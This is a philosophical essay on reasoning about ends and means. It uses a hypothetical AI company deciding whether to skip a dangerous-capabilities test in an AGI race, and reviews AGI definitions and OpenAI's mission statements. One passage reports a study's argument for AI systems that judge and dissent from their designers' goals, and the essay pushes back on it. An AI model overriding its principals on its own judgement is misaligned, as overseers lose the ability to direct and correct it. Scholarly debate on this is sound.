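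Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, takes Aristotle's denial literally. She argues that if deciding what counts as the end is deliberation about "things toward the end", it is unclear what "deliberation about the end" could add. She also notes that when Aristotle inquires into happiness, he uses verbs such as "consider" and "define" but never the verb for "deliberate". In her reading, he limits deliberation to choices within our power and thinks that our ends come from nature, which for human beings includes language and politics. She may well be right about Aristotle, but her reading leaves Tarn's aim open to argument because it allows other kinds of reasoning about ends. Tarn's directors can also change their aim by voting again.

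### Build what?

Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, gives an example from engineering. In the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and the company Matra Transport spent about half a billion francs on Aramis, a transport system that was supposed to carry each passenger to his destination without changes or stops. Millgram responds to the suggestion that somebody should build it by asking "build what?" No supplier could bid for a part on the basis of that description, so the designers still had to finish deciding what they wanted.

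Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, defines this kind of thinking more exactly. Slightly simplified, his account requires three things of a new end if it is to specify an old one:

1. Anything that achieved the new end would also achieve the old one.
2. The new end adds detail about what to do, or about where, when, how, why, by whom or for whom to do it.
3. The added detail is relevant to the old end.

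For example, someone who wants to learn an instrument might decide to learn the cello well enough to join an amateur orchestra. This is a more specific version of her original aim, not a means to it, and she couldn't have deduced it from that aim. Richardson thinks we can make our ends more specific because they aren't absolute. Wanting to learn an instrument doesn't commit her to taking every chance to learn any instrument, so she can turn down a free trombone without going against her aim.

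The danger is that people will specify their ends however they like. A company could interpret its mission to cover whatever it already planned to do. Richardson raises this problem in his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, where he notes that a person's other ends also bear on how she specifies any one of them. In his view, a good specification makes her ends fit together and support one another, and she may have to revise any of them, including the one she started with. This standard is much harder to meet for someone who cares about many things than for a fanatic who cares about only one.

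### Roast pork and careers

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that people often misjudge ends because they consider them apart from the means of achieving them. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he retells Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside. The owners scorch their fingers on the pigs, put their fingers in their mouths and like the taste. From then on they build houses, shut pigs inside and burn the houses down. Dewey argues that this would not be absurd if we could value an end without considering the means, because the owners get the pork they wanted.

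Dewey calls an aim an *end-in-view*, meaning an outcome that a person foresees and uses to guide what she is doing now. An aim is therefore a kind of tool, like a target for someone learning to shoot, and some aims guide people better than others. He also argues that anything we achieve has consequences of its own. If Tarn won the race, its staff would immediately have to control the system and protect it from a rival with a strong reason to steal it, so a director who pictures only the announcement overlooks most of what she is choosing.

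David Schmidtz's "Choosing Ends" (1994) explains how someone can choose a final end for a reason. A student may want a career she can care about without yet wanting to be a nurse. She can satisfy her desire only by coming to want something else for its own sake, such as nursing people well. Schmidtz calls an end like hers *maieutic*, from the Greek word for midwifery, because she achieves it by acquiring other ends. She can ask beforehand whether nursing would suit her and hold her interest, even though as a nurse she won't look after patients in order to have a career she cares about.

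Tarn's founders may have entered the race because they wanted something worth giving their working lives to. If the race has left them exhausted and ashamed, it has failed to give them that, and they have reason to look for another project. But this test is too easy to pass, since members of a violent cult may also have found something to live for.

### Two ways to benefit humanity

Suppose Tarn's charter, like OpenAI's, includes the aim of benefiting all of humanity. Tarn has only enough computing power for one large project over the next five years, and the directors consider two ways of making that aim specific. One is to build a system that does most paid work more cheaply than people can, and to pay every adult in the world an equal share of the profits. The other is to give every health clinic a free system that helps nurses diagnose and treat common illnesses.

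The directors can first check whether each project would achieve the original aim. If the automation project made a profit of $100 billion a year, and Tarn divided it equally among roughly six billion adults, each would get about $17. A translator who had lost her job to the system would still be much worse off, so Tarn could complete this project without benefiting everybody. Its supporters might answer that prices would fall and that governments could tax the gains and compensate her. They may be right, but Tarn can't pass tax laws. Aristotle says that when we deliberate we may count on what our friends will do for us, but no government has promised Tarn its help.

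The clinic project also fits better with Tarn's other aims. Tarn intends never to train a system that it can't control, and helping nurses with common illnesses takes a far less capable system than replacing most workers. The directors could also find out early if they were wrong. They could try the system in fifty clinics, compare the patients with those in fifty others, and stop if it did harm. The effects of replacing most paid work would be clear only after a great many people had lost their jobs.

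There is also a serious case for a system that could do most human work, since it might discover new medicines too, and the total benefit could be far greater. A director who was confident that Tarn could control the system and that governments would share out the gains might reasonably prefer it. If the reasons left the two projects on a par, Tarn could choose either. But so far nobody has given Tarn grounds for that confidence, so the clinic project is the better specification.

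Suppose the trial then shows that the nurses were already good at recognising malaria and that patients were dying because the clinics had run out of drugs. The directors change the project to predicting shortages, so that drugs arrive in time. They have revised their aim twice without settling what human benefit ultimately is. They only needed to know that recovering from malaria is a benefit and that losing your livelihood for $17 isn't one.

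### AGI as the goal of a whole field

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues apply similar standards to a research field. In a 2025 paper against AGI as a guiding goal, they identify six "traps" that make it harder to choose goals well, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

Three of the traps come mainly from vagueness. In the *illusion of consensus*, people use the same word and assume they want the same thing. The problem, according to the paper, is that their disagreement stays hidden. Researchers also disagree about what privacy and fairness are, but many of them know it and argue about it openly. *Generality debt* means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The paper lists eight senses of "general" in machine learning, including how many kinds of task a system can do, whether it works on new data, and whether its performance surprises people. Vague goals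 also lead to *supercharging bad science*, because no experiment could refute researchers' claims about them. In one case, researchers took a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of imagination.

The other traps concern how a goal gets chosen. *Presuming value-neutrality* means treating the choice as purely technical when it is partly ethical or political. A *goal lottery* happens when luck or money makes a goal popular regardless of its merits. According to the paper, researchers neglected deep learning for decades for reasons that turned out to be poor, and it revived in the 2010s partly because suitable hardware happened to be available. *Normalized exclusion* leaves the choice to a few people and gives little say to those the technology will affect, experts from other disciplines, and researchers who can't afford enormous amounts of computing.

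The paper recommends stating goals much more specifically, pursuing many goals by many methods instead of one, and including more communities and disciplines in choosing them. It then responds to the view that AGI is a good guiding goal that only needs a better definition. The best example of this approach is a 2023 proposal by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues for levels of AGI, modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit they can't rule out a definition that would avoid the traps. But they think people are attracted to AGI largely because they want one great goal for the whole field, which conflicts with pursuing many. They also think a careful definition can't contain the hype around the term, and that grand unifying goals distract researchers from what people need.

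This argument applies better to a field than to a company. A field with many goals has room for a firm that pursues AGI, just as it should have had room for deep learning when that was unfashionable. The unifying goal the paper would accept, supporting and benefiting human beings, is also vaguer than most definitions of AGI. The paper is right that we have well-established ways of checking whether technology meets the needs of patients or consumers, but someone first has to specify which people and which needs, as Tarn's directors did.

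### Values inside the definition

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, three of the same authors, had already argued in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that each definition of AGI depends on a judgement about what is worth building. They describe intelligence as a *thick* concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like health. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar's test is whether a system can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Steve Wozniak's is whether a machine can go into an average American home and make coffee. A company that aimed at one of these would hire different people and build different things than if it aimed at the other, and neither choice follows from the meaning of "intelligence".

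The study also criticises definitions of intelligence as only skill at achieving whatever goals an agent has, as in Russell's standard model. It argues that such definitions help bring about machines that can pursue their designers' goals but can't question them. The alternative would be machines that judge for themselves whether a goal is worthwhile and can dissent if they think it isn't.

This complaint overstates the influence of definitions. Developers already train language models to refuse some requests, however they define intelligence. A machine that could dissent would also be dangerous if it could act on bad judgement, so a developer might want to hear its objections without letting it act on them. But the complaint does identify a real risk. If a machine takes its goal from Tarn, and Tarn's engineers regard the goal as the directors' business, a bad goal may go unquestioned for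 a long time.

The study's remedy is for more people to take part. It draws on Dewey, who saw democracy as a way for people to use their intelligence together, and on Elizabeth Anderson, who illustrates the idea with community forestry groups in India and Nepal. Women used the forests most, but many groups allowed only one member per household, usually a man, and met when women were busy with housework. This made the groups less fair and their management of the forests less efficient. Apart from any right the women had to take part, they were the people who knew most about what the forests were for.

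### Two scores for one model

An aim can also cause trouble when nobody has agreed on what would count as achieving it. Suppose Tarn and its rival are racing to AGI, and both have said that an AGI should be able to solve a certain set of puzzles that people find easy. The examiners connect every company's model to the puzzles with the same software, and Tarn's model solves six in ten. Tarn's engineers then write special software for their own model, which lets it solve nearly all of them. Tarn announces that it has built AGI, and its rival replies that the improvement came from the software.

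Both scores can be correct. The lower one shows how Tarn's model compares with others when all have the same equipment, and the higher one shows what it can do with equipment made for it. The two companies can't settle which score matters until they decide whether AGI means a model on its own or a model with its tools.

Even then, they would have to decide whether puzzles are the right test. OpenAI's definition of AGI concerns economically valuable work, which the puzzles don't measure. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. François Chollet, who created ARC, a well-known puzzle test for AI, has proposed that we will have AGI when nobody can devise a test that is easy for people and impossible for AI. By his standard, the right response to a perfect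 score is to try to write another test.

If Tarn and its rival chose different tests, each could claim to have won, and neither would know when to stop. They could prevent this by agreeing on a test beforehand, but a clear test doesn't make an aim worthwhile. The record for most parameters is worthless, even though anyone can check which model holds it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues have a related fear that ARC itself has become one more score for companies to chase.

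### Whether they wanted it all along

An instrumentalist can accept nearly everything in these examples and still deny that anyone has reasoned about final ends. She can say that Tarn's directors had always wanted people to be healthier, and that deliberation only showed them what they wanted and how to get it. Bernard Williams, who tied reasons to existing motives, counted deciding what would make for an entertaining evening as deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes practical reason, on views like his, as the capacity to work out what our existing motives commit us to.

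Fehige's *Instrumentalism* (2001) offers a theory of desire that would support this reply. Roughly, something is dear to a person if imagining it fully and vividly would please her. She needn't be thinking about it now. A plumber concentrating on a dripping tap still cares about his children. Fehige suggests asking how she would feel when calm, sober and awake, and whether she would be happier imagining the thing than its opposite. So a director who pictures a working clinic in detail and is delighted has found a desire she already had.

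This view is sometimes plainly right. A man who orders fish and then smells the soup at the next table may realise that he wanted soup. The view is less convincing when several different aims would have pleased the same person. Suppose the director had first spent an afternoon imagining cheap electricity in every village, become devoted to that, and never thought much about clinics. If what she ends up wanting depends on what she happened to consider first, she probably had no settled desire to discover.

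The instrumentalist could answer that the director really wanted whatever she would want after properly considering all the possibilities. This answer depends on what counts as considering them properly. If it includes checking that a new aim still serves the old one and fits with her other aims, the instrumentalist has adopted Richardson's standards for reasoning about ends. Saying that the director wanted the result all along would then add nothing to the case for it. Fehige openly says that he can adjust the details of his concept of desire to suit its role in a theory of rationality. That is a legitimate way to build a theory, but it makes it hard to cite what people "already wanted" as independent evidence that they never reason about ends.

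Instrumentalists usually deal with conflicting desires by giving more weight to the stronger one or by looking for the best overall compromise. Specification can instead remove the conflict by changing what the person wants. If Tarn wants both to be first and to be careful, it could aim to be the first developer to release a superintelligence that has passed every test. Skipping a test would then no longer bring it closer to its aim. In his dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, Millgram defends the related idea that learning what we really desire can reveal conflicts that rationally require us to revise our desires.

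The founder who would gladly see humanity disappear is harder to correct through deliberation. She can specify her aim and fit everything else she cares about around it, and if she cares about little else, she may never find a reason to change her mind. To say that she is mistaken, her critics need an argument about what is worth pursuing or what she owes to other people. Tarn's directors are easier to criticize, because their charter mentions all of humanity and they can't spell that out without deciding what happens to the translator.

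## Whether a method can be judged without judging its end

Tarn's directors hire a consultant and ask her whether they should skip the test for dangerous capabilities. She has no opinion on superintelligence and doesn't want to form one. She knows only that Tarn intends to be first, believes it must decide now to skip the test to do so, and hasn't made that decision. Whether she can answer without judging Tarn's aim depends on what "should" means and on what is wrong with intending an end while refusing the means.

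### Two versions of the rule

Philosophers state the rule about means and ends in two ways. According to the *narrow-scope* version, if you intend an end and believe you will achieve it only if you intend a certain means, then rationality requires you to intend the means. According to the *wide-scope* version, rationality requires you not to combine that intention and that belief with failing to intend the means. "Scope" refers to how much of the sentence the requirement covers. If E stands for intending the end, B for the belief about the means, M for intending the means and R for "rationality requires", the two versions are:

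- Narrow: if E and B, then R(M)
- Wide: R(if E and B, then M)

Tarn has both the intention and the belief, so the narrow version implies that rationality requires Tarn to decide to skip the test. The wide version doesn't imply this, because Tarn can also satisfy it by giving up its intention to be first or its belief that it has to skip the test to win. A rule against drinking and driving works similarly, since someone who had planned to do both can obey it by giving up either.

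The narrow version also stops applying to Tarn if Tarn gives up its aim, so the two versions differ mainly in what they imply while Tarn still has it. If the narrow version is correct, the consultant can tell the directors that, as things stand, rationality requires them to skip the test. If the wide version is correct, she can tell them only that something has to change.

### Giving yourself a reason

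The best-known objection to the narrow version is that it allows *bootstrapping*, in which people give themselves reasons merely by adopting an attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to stay in power and believes he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If the narrow version is true, and we ought to do what rationality requires, then he ought to intend the murder. On the same assumptions, Tarn's directors could make it true that they ought to skip the test, just by voting to be first.

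John Broome, an early defender of the wide version, found the same problem in reasoning about beliefs. As Kiesewetter and Worsnip report, he pointed out that every proposition entails itself. So if believing a proposition made it reasonable to believe whatever that proposition entails, every belief would make itself reasonable, including the belief that the earth is flat.

It is irrational not to take what you believe are the means to your ends, but Stephen Darwall argued in *Impartial Reason* (1983) that this irrationality may be only a failure of coherence, which has no implications for what anyone has reason to do. He therefore rejected the inference that someone who doesn't take those means must be ignoring a reason. That inference, which also relies on bootstrapping, is the first step in an argument for desire-based theories, which concludes that our reasons must depend on our ends.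 If Darwall is right, the consultant can call Tarn incoherent without conceding that its ambition counts in favour of skipping the test.

Defenders of the narrow version have ways to avoid bootstrapping. Korsgaard holds that the rule binds us only if other norms support the end, so adopting an end doesn't by itself create a requirement. Others accept that rationality requires the ruler to intend the murder but deny that this gives him any reason to do so. The second answer keeps the rule but helps Tarn's defenders much less, because they wanted to show that skipping the test was justified.

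### Are all three exits equally good?

The wide version may treat Tarn's three exits too evenly. Suppose one director hates the idea of skipping the test and, without new evidence, talks himself into believing that Tarn can win without skipping it. His attitudes are now coherent, so he satisfies the wide version just as well as a director who gave up the race, but what he did seems less rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* adds that giving up an end can look more like escaping the requirement than complying with it. For example, a man who sells his dog is no longer bound by the rule that dog owners must keep their dogs on a lead, but he hasn't obeyed it.

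Broome, John Brunero and others reply that separate rules govern how people move from one attitude to another. The director's new belief breaks a rule against wishful thinking, and would break it even if his attitudes had been coherent from the start. But if Tarn's engineers found a way to run the whole test in a week, changing the belief would be the best of the three options. This reply seems right, since we can say that a company's accounts don't add up without implying that every way of making them add up is honest.

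The objection about escaping the rule matters less here. Giving up the race ends Tarn's incoherence whether it counts as obeying the rule or escaping it, and a critic who prefers this option has to argue for it on other grounds.

### Why be coherent?

None of this shows that Tarn has any reason to be coherent. Niko Kolodny raised this problem in "Why Be Rational?" (2005). Evidence that something is true is a reason to believe it, and the good an action would do is a reason to intend it. But an attitude's fit with your other attitudes doesn't seem to be a reason to believe or intend anything. Tarn's directors wouldn't decide whether a rival was close behind by asking which answer would make their attitudes fit together best.

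Even if coherent people do better on the whole, that doesn't help much, because a habit can be worth having without being worth exercising every time. People can also become coherent by changing the attitude they should have kept.

Kolodny concludes that coherence only appears to give us reasons. On his *transparency account*, someone who tells Tarn it is being irrational is pointing out what Tarn already believes it has reason to do. The account fits a director who is convinced that Tarn must win at any cost but can't bring himself to act. It fits Tarn as a whole less well, since most of its directors think it shouldn't be in the race. Kiesewetter and Worsnip also object that irrationality looks like a fault to other people, who may not share the beliefs of the person they are criticising. *Kolodny on the normativity of rationality* argues that the account fails, and outlines an alternative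 on which rationality does have normative force.

Another possibility is that incoherence always involves some further mistake. Perhaps Tarn's evidence doesn't support its belief about the test, or it ought not to intend to be first, or it ought to intend to skip the test. The consultant could then be sure something was wrong without knowing what. But some ends are optional. Suppose that when Tarn was free to choose between detecting cancer and warning of floods, it chose cancer detection and correctly believed it had to order scans that day, but didn't intend to order them. Tarn was allowed to pursue the project and allowed not to, so it was also allowed not to order the scans. Its attitudes were still incoherent together, even though each was acceptable alone.

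Benjamin Kiesewetter answers that an agent in this position is liable to waste resources on an intention it won't carry out. Jonathan Way similarly points to the effort of tracking progress towards an end and looking for ways to achieve it. This is often a good answer for companies, since Tarn would be paying a team to work on a project that couldn't succeed. But the waste might be worth it if it kept Tarn from doing something terrible. A company that paid its engineers to sit idle because it wouldn't skip a safety test would be badly run, but it would do less harm than one that skipped the test and won.

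### Governing oneself

Michael Bratman argues that we have a reason to govern our own lives and that means-end coherence is part of doing so. Someone who intends an end but won't intend the means she believes are necessary isn't fully in charge of what she does. This reason for coherence doesn't depend on the consequences of incoherence.

Bratman's account has a problem when someone can't give up an end. Once you have been drinking, you can obey the rule against drinking and driving only by not driving. Suppose that one founder controls Tarn and is so obsessed with winning that she can't give up either that aim or her belief that she has to skip the test. She can then become coherent only by deciding to skip it. If she has a reason to be coherent, and a reason for an end is also a reason for whatever is necessary to achieve it, she has a reason to skip the test. Bootstrapping therefore returns,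 even though she began with the wide version of the rule.

Bratman replies that someone who can't revise an end isn't governing herself in that part of her life, so she loses her reason to be coherent there. Brunero objects that the founder might not know she can't revise her end. She could think carefully about whether to race, decide to go on, and then decide how to win, without ever finding out that she couldn't have decided otherwise, and this looks very much like governing herself. Bratman also concedes that rationality still requires coherence when the reason for it is gone, so his account doesn't provide a reason every time the requirement applies.

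It is also unclear how well the argument applies to a company. Most of us think it matters that people run their own lives, but it is less obvious that Tarn's control over its own affairs matters, apart from how it affects staff, owners and everyone else.

Brunero nevertheless defends coherence, and wrote a book on its normativity, *Instrumental Rationality* (2020). Kiesewetter and Worsnip link part of the book to the idea that incoherent attitudes can't all succeed. A belief succeeds if it is true, and an intention succeeds if the agent carries it out. If Tarn's belief is true and Tarn never decides to skip the test, it won't win, so its intention will fail. If it wins anyway, its belief was false. The consultant can work this out without knowing whether winning would be good. But Kolodny could still ask why Tarn should want all its attitudes to succeed, when the success of one of them might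 be a disaster.

Alex Worsnip gives a more promising answer. He thinks considerations of coherence are reasons to structure our deliberation by treating incoherent combinations as off-limits, rather than reasons for any particular belief or intention. When Tarn's directors meet, they can discuss racing without the test, leaving the race, or looking for evidence that they could test and still win. They shouldn't consider a plan to win that omits what they all believe winning requires. Worsnip thinks it is simply fitting to deliberate like this. Critics doubt that he has met Kolodny's challenge, and someone who demands a further benefit from coherence will not be satisfied. But his proposal explains why the consultant's criticism would be useful to all three directors, including the two who hope Tarn will give up the race.

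### Raz's "myth"

Joseph Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, argues that the debate gives too much importance to having an end. In his view, the reasons for taking a means come from the value of what it leads to, whether or not the agent is aiming at it. He describes Annabel, who cares only about her career and not about feeding her two-year-old. Although feeding the child isn't one of her ends, she plainly has a reason to do it, and so a reason to buy food. But a man who makes it his goal to kill someone doesn't gain a reason to buy poison by doing so. Schroeder (2005), in *Instrumental Mythology*, sums up the thesis as the claim that no reasons are instrumental in a way that has anything to do with ends.

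Raz thinks the wide version of the rule doesn't avoid bootstrapping. If Tarn has a reason not to be incoherent, he argues, it has a reason to do anything that would make it coherent. Deciding to skip the test would do that, so Tarn has a reason to skip it. Broome rejects this inference. You may have a reason to relieve your hunger, and killing yourself would relieve it, but you don't seem to have any reason to kill yourself. Raz can answer that you do have one, but that other reasons outweigh it so heavily that nobody would bother to mention it. But Broome's side can use this answer too. If a reason far too weak to matter is harmless in the case of hunger, it is also harmless in the case of the test, so Raz has no objection left.

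On Raz's own account, Tarn isn't working properly. If a woman says she has resolved to buy a car and knows she must make an offer, but never intends to make one, something has gone wrong whether or not she should buy the car. Raz locates the fault in how she forms her intentions, which makes her a less effective agent. The result may still be better than if she had functioned well. Similarly, Tarn's failure to decide could be a defect in how it is run even if everyone else is better off for it.

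It might even be more than luck. Nomy Arpaly has suggested that people sometimes fail to pursue an end because they have realised, not quite consciously, that they shouldn't. Two of Tarn's directors think it should stay out of the race. If they keep postponing the vote on the test, their reluctance may reflect better judgement than the intention it obstructs. Raz accepts this possibility but insists that someone who can neither pursue an end nor give it up is still being irrational.

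Wallace had instead traced the fault to inconsistent beliefs. Tarn believes that it can be first, that it can be first only if it also intends to skip the test, and that it has no such intention. Raz accepts for the sake of argument that these beliefs conflict, but he thinks the conflict is only a symptom. He argues that false beliefs about what we can do are harmful mainly because they make us waste effort on the impossible, and someone who isn't taking the means may not be making that effort. He also denies that a contradiction by itself gives us a reason to change our minds, since we already know that some of our beliefs are false and finding a contradiction tells us little more.

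This goes a little too far. An auditor who finds three figures that can't all be correct has no reason to alter one at random, but she has reason to check them, especially if people are about to rely on them. Tarn's incoherence gives its directors a similar reason to recheck the aim, the belief and the test before they do anything irreversible.

Raz also denies that failing to take the means to one's ends is a special kind of irrationality. In his example, one teacher believes he ought to care about how well he teaches but doesn't care. Another does care and believes that detailed comments on essays are essential, yet doesn't write them. Both are weak-willed, one in adopting an end and the other in pursuing it. The comparison counts against the idea that reason has a special authority over means that it lacks over ends. Wallace, in *Comment on Raz*, agrees that taking the means is part of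 functioning well but thinks this doesn't explain the rule's full normative significance. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, most philosophers who now share Raz's doubts have extended them to coherence in general.

### How reasons pass from ends to means

An end worth pursuing gives us some reason to pursue the means to it, even if merely having an end does not. Philosophers call this the *transmission* of reasons. In Raz's version, when we have a reason to do something and no other reason defeats it, we have a reason to follow any one of the plans that would help us do it. Someone with a good enough reason to be in Oxford has a reason to drive there or take the train, but not to do both.

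It is surprisingly hard to say how much of the reason for an end carries over to a means, since the means may have drawbacks that the end doesn't. Suppose you ought to take a job in Alaska and could get there by flying or by sailing for free. Flying would cost more than you would earn, so it isn't true that you ought to fly just because you ought to get there.

A moral objection to the means can also be a reason not to pursue the end, even when nobody has found anything wrong with the end itself. In another of the Stanford entry's cases, a college needs unanimous agreement to improve its policy, and one old don resists every change, so the reformers can succeed only by killing him. Some philosophers deny that the reformers have any reason to kill him, while others think they have a tiny one that nobody would mention. On either view, the reformers ought to give up on the reform because it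 would require murder.

A good means to part of an aim can defeat the rest of it. Suppose Kenny has to bake a loaf and a cake for a display. Baking an enormous loaf would give him the loaf but leave no flour for the cake. Tarn would make the same mistake if it had reason to build a system that was both capable and safe, but spent its entire budget on making the system capable.

A means can also contribute to a good result without being worth using. Suppose a doctor is about to give a patient a drug that is sure to relieve her pain. He could add a second drug that would first cancel the effect of the first and then combine with it to relieve the pain. The second drug would help cause the relief, but the patient would have been fine without it, so the doctor seems to have no reason to give it, however cheap it is. Someone who defends Tarn's work by pointing to a cure it would help produce should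 therefore ask whether patients would have had the same cure at the same time anyway.

A harder case is Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book and can do so only if he accepts the commission. But if he accepts, he will very probably never write the review. Professor Dispatch is in the same position except that he would very probably write it. Dispatch seems to have a stronger reason to accept, and perhaps Procrastinate ought to refuse, even though accepting is necessary for something he ought to do.

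Kiesewetter resists this conclusion. If Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, and also ought to refuse, he can't do everything he ought to do. Kiesewetter thinks we can avoid this by saying he ought to accept and then write. It would indeed be strange if Procrastinate could excuse himself from the review by citing his own laziness.

Suppose it would be best for everyone if Tarn trained a powerful medical model and then tested it thoroughly. Training the model is a necessary first step, but Tarn's record suggests that it would then skip the test. If Kiesewetter is right, Tarn ought to do both, and its unreliability doesn't excuse it from either. But an editor who knows Procrastinate should send the book to someone else, and an investor who knows Tarn should be just as cautious. Even if an aim is worth pursuing and the first step is necessary, it may be unwise to help this particular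 company take that step.

### Effective means to a worthless end

The hardest case for judging methods alone is an end that an agent has no reason to pursue. Suppose Tarn wants the record for the model with the most parameters and can get it only by buying 50,000 more processors. If the record is worthless, Tarn seems to have no reason to buy them, even if buying them would win the record.

A desire-based theorist may object that Tarn's directors have a reason to pursue the record because they want it. She would then be rejecting the description of the case, not the claim about what follows from it. Both sides can agree that if there is no reason to pursue an end, the end can't supply a reason for the means.

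Tarn could have other reasons to buy the processors, such as speeding up its work on cancer or keeping a promise to a supplier to take them. If Tarn is going to chase the record whatever anybody says, it also has reason to do so safely, for instance by making its new model hard to steal. It has this reason because a stolen model could harm people, and the reason would be just as strong if Tarn thought security was a waste of money.

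Raz allows that adopting an end can make a difference when the end is worth having. Someone with no interest in stamps may have no reason to buy a rare one, while a collector does, because the purchase has a point as part of a collection. Raz suggests that her goal activates a conditional reason she had all along. Tarn's choice of cancer detection over flood warning could likewise make a set of scans more worth buying than a set of river gauges. However, this doesn't help with the record, because choosing a worthless project doesn't make it good.

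More likely, being first in the race has some value, but the danger outweighs it. Raz's principle still implies that being first gives Tarn no reason to skip the test. He gives the example of choosing among three films, A, B and C, when you have time for only one. If you should see A or B and not C, you have reason to buy a ticket for A or for B, but none to buy one for C, even though C is a good film. Other philosophers would say that you have some reason to buy a ticket for C but stronger reasons not to. The practical result for Tarn is the same, because neither view implies that Tarn ought to skip the test.

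### Four answers for the directors

The consultant can now distinguish four judgements that the directors might have been asking for.

| Judgement about skipping the test | What she has to know | Does she have to judge the end? |
|---|---|---|
| It would be effective | What Tarn is trying to achieve and what would happen if it skipped the test | No |
| It would be coherent with Tarn's aims | What Tarn intends and believes | No |
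| It would be within moral limits | What Tarn owes to other people, and sometimes what the risk is for | Sometimes |
| Tarn ought to do it | The reasons for and against it | Yes, unless something else already rules it out |

A method can be coherent without being effective. If Tarn's engineers have misjudged the rival and six weeks would make no difference, skipping the test would fit Tarn's intentions and beliefs but achieve nothing. To judge effectiveness, the consultant also needs to know what being first means, since the quickest way to an announcement may not be the quickest way to a product that hospitals can use. But she doesn't need to know whether either is worth having. Similarly, a locksmith can tell which tool will open a safe without knowing whose safe it is, although we may think he should find out before opening it.

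Some moral limits also don't depend on the end. If Tarn plans to tell customers that it ran a test when it didn't, the consultant can object to the lie without considering what Tarn hopes to gain by it. Limits on risk do depend on the end. A surgeon may cut a patient open to remove a tumour, but not to win a bet about how fast she can operate. The wound and the danger might be the same in both cases, so we can't say whether the danger is acceptable until we know what the operation is for and how much that matters.

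If Tarn asks people to bear a serious risk so that it can be first, the consultant has to form some view of whether being first is important enough to justify that risk, though she doesn't have to rank all of Tarn's possible aims. A defender may want critics to judge only the safety of Tarn's methods, but they often can't, because how safe the methods need to be depends partly on what we would get in return.

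It is also a mistake to think of every method as a way to produce something. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of knocking before you enter someone's room. You may knock because that is what respecting their privacy amounts to, without thinking of the knock as a means to a state in which their privacy is respected. Running the test could be like this for Tarn. If its directors test because they owe it to the people their model could harm, a faster way to make the same product doesn't replace the test.

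Tarn's directors probably wanted the last judgement, about what Tarn ought to do, and it is easy to make by accident. The consultant might say "If you want to be first, you should skip the test", meaning only that this is how to win. The directors do want to be first, so they record her advice as "We should skip the test". The wide version of the rule blocks that inference. To recommend skipping the test, she would have to think that winning was worth the danger.

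Advising against it can be easier. If skipping the test would wrong people whatever Tarn hoped to achieve, the consultant can tell the directors not to skip it without considering the value of being first. But if Tarn can't win without skipping the test, her advice implies that it ought to give up trying to win, just as the college ought to give up its reform. She would then have advised Tarn to leave the race without deciding whether winning it would be good.

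## Whether building advanced AI is an end or a means

If Tarn's directors ask their consultant whether they should be in the race at all, she will want to know why they entered it. A director who answers that people will get cures sooner is treating the race as a means, and an instrumentalist can check whether it is a good one. Whether reason can judge final ends matters only if the director says she wants superintelligence for its own sake. Real developers have published their reasons, and nearly all of them describe building AI as a means to something else.

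### What OpenAI says it is for

OpenAI's 2018 charter states its mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) [...] benefits all of humanity". OpenAI plans to try to build safe AGI itself, but would also count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped others do so. If a careful project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. A company that cared above all about building AGI itself would have no reason to make this promise.

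Former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and others make this point in *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter against OpenAI's plan to free its business from its nonprofit's control. They argue that OpenAI is trying to build AGI but that "building AGI is not its mission". They quote its president, Greg Brockman, who said "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

The mission is still ambiguous. OpenAI might mean that *if* anybody builds AGI, it should benefit everyone, in which case a world without AGI would satisfy the mission. Or OpenAI might mean that AGI should exist *and* benefit everyone. The charter fits the second reading better, because it describes the outcome that others might achieve as safe and beneficial AGI. On that reading, OpenAI's end includes somebody building AGI, and building it at OpenAI is a means to that end.

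OpenAI also professes a final end beyond building AGI. In a post about its structure, OpenAI (2024) explained that its words and approach had changed over the years "to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity". So someone who thinks that nobody should build AGI rejects more of OpenAI's plan than someone who would just prefer a different builder, but both can accept that final end.

OpenAI says it is building AGI itself because it must be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affects society, and policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This treats building AGI as a necessary means, which people can dispute with evidence. For instance, a government can block a release without having trained a model.

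Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, found other wordings of the mission in OpenAI's tax filings. In the filing for 2016, OpenAI said it wanted to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, and to help the world build safe AI. From 2021 its mission was to *build* general-purpose AI that benefits humanity, and in 2022 it added "safely". In the filing for 2024 it dropped both "build" and "safely" and returned to the charter's wording. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies the accountability of nonprofits, takes the removal of "safely" as a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products.

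The missing word is weak evidence for Ebrahim's worry, because OpenAI still promises safety research in its charter. The same edit removed a phrase about being "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which is stronger evidence. OpenAI's filings for 2021 to 2023 described building AI as its mission, while its charter described building it as a means, and the company kept training models throughout. We can't tell from either text alone what OpenAI would choose if building AI conflicted with the purpose it is meant to serve.

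The formula has since stayed the same, and OpenAI (2026) repeated it in a policy agenda in June. But in *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), added the goal of putting "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". He presents this as a means too, because he fears that a handful of companies could otherwise control superintelligence and hold most of the power. Someone who shares his fear might prefer that nobody build superintelligence, so his argument also needs the premise that somebody will.

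### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

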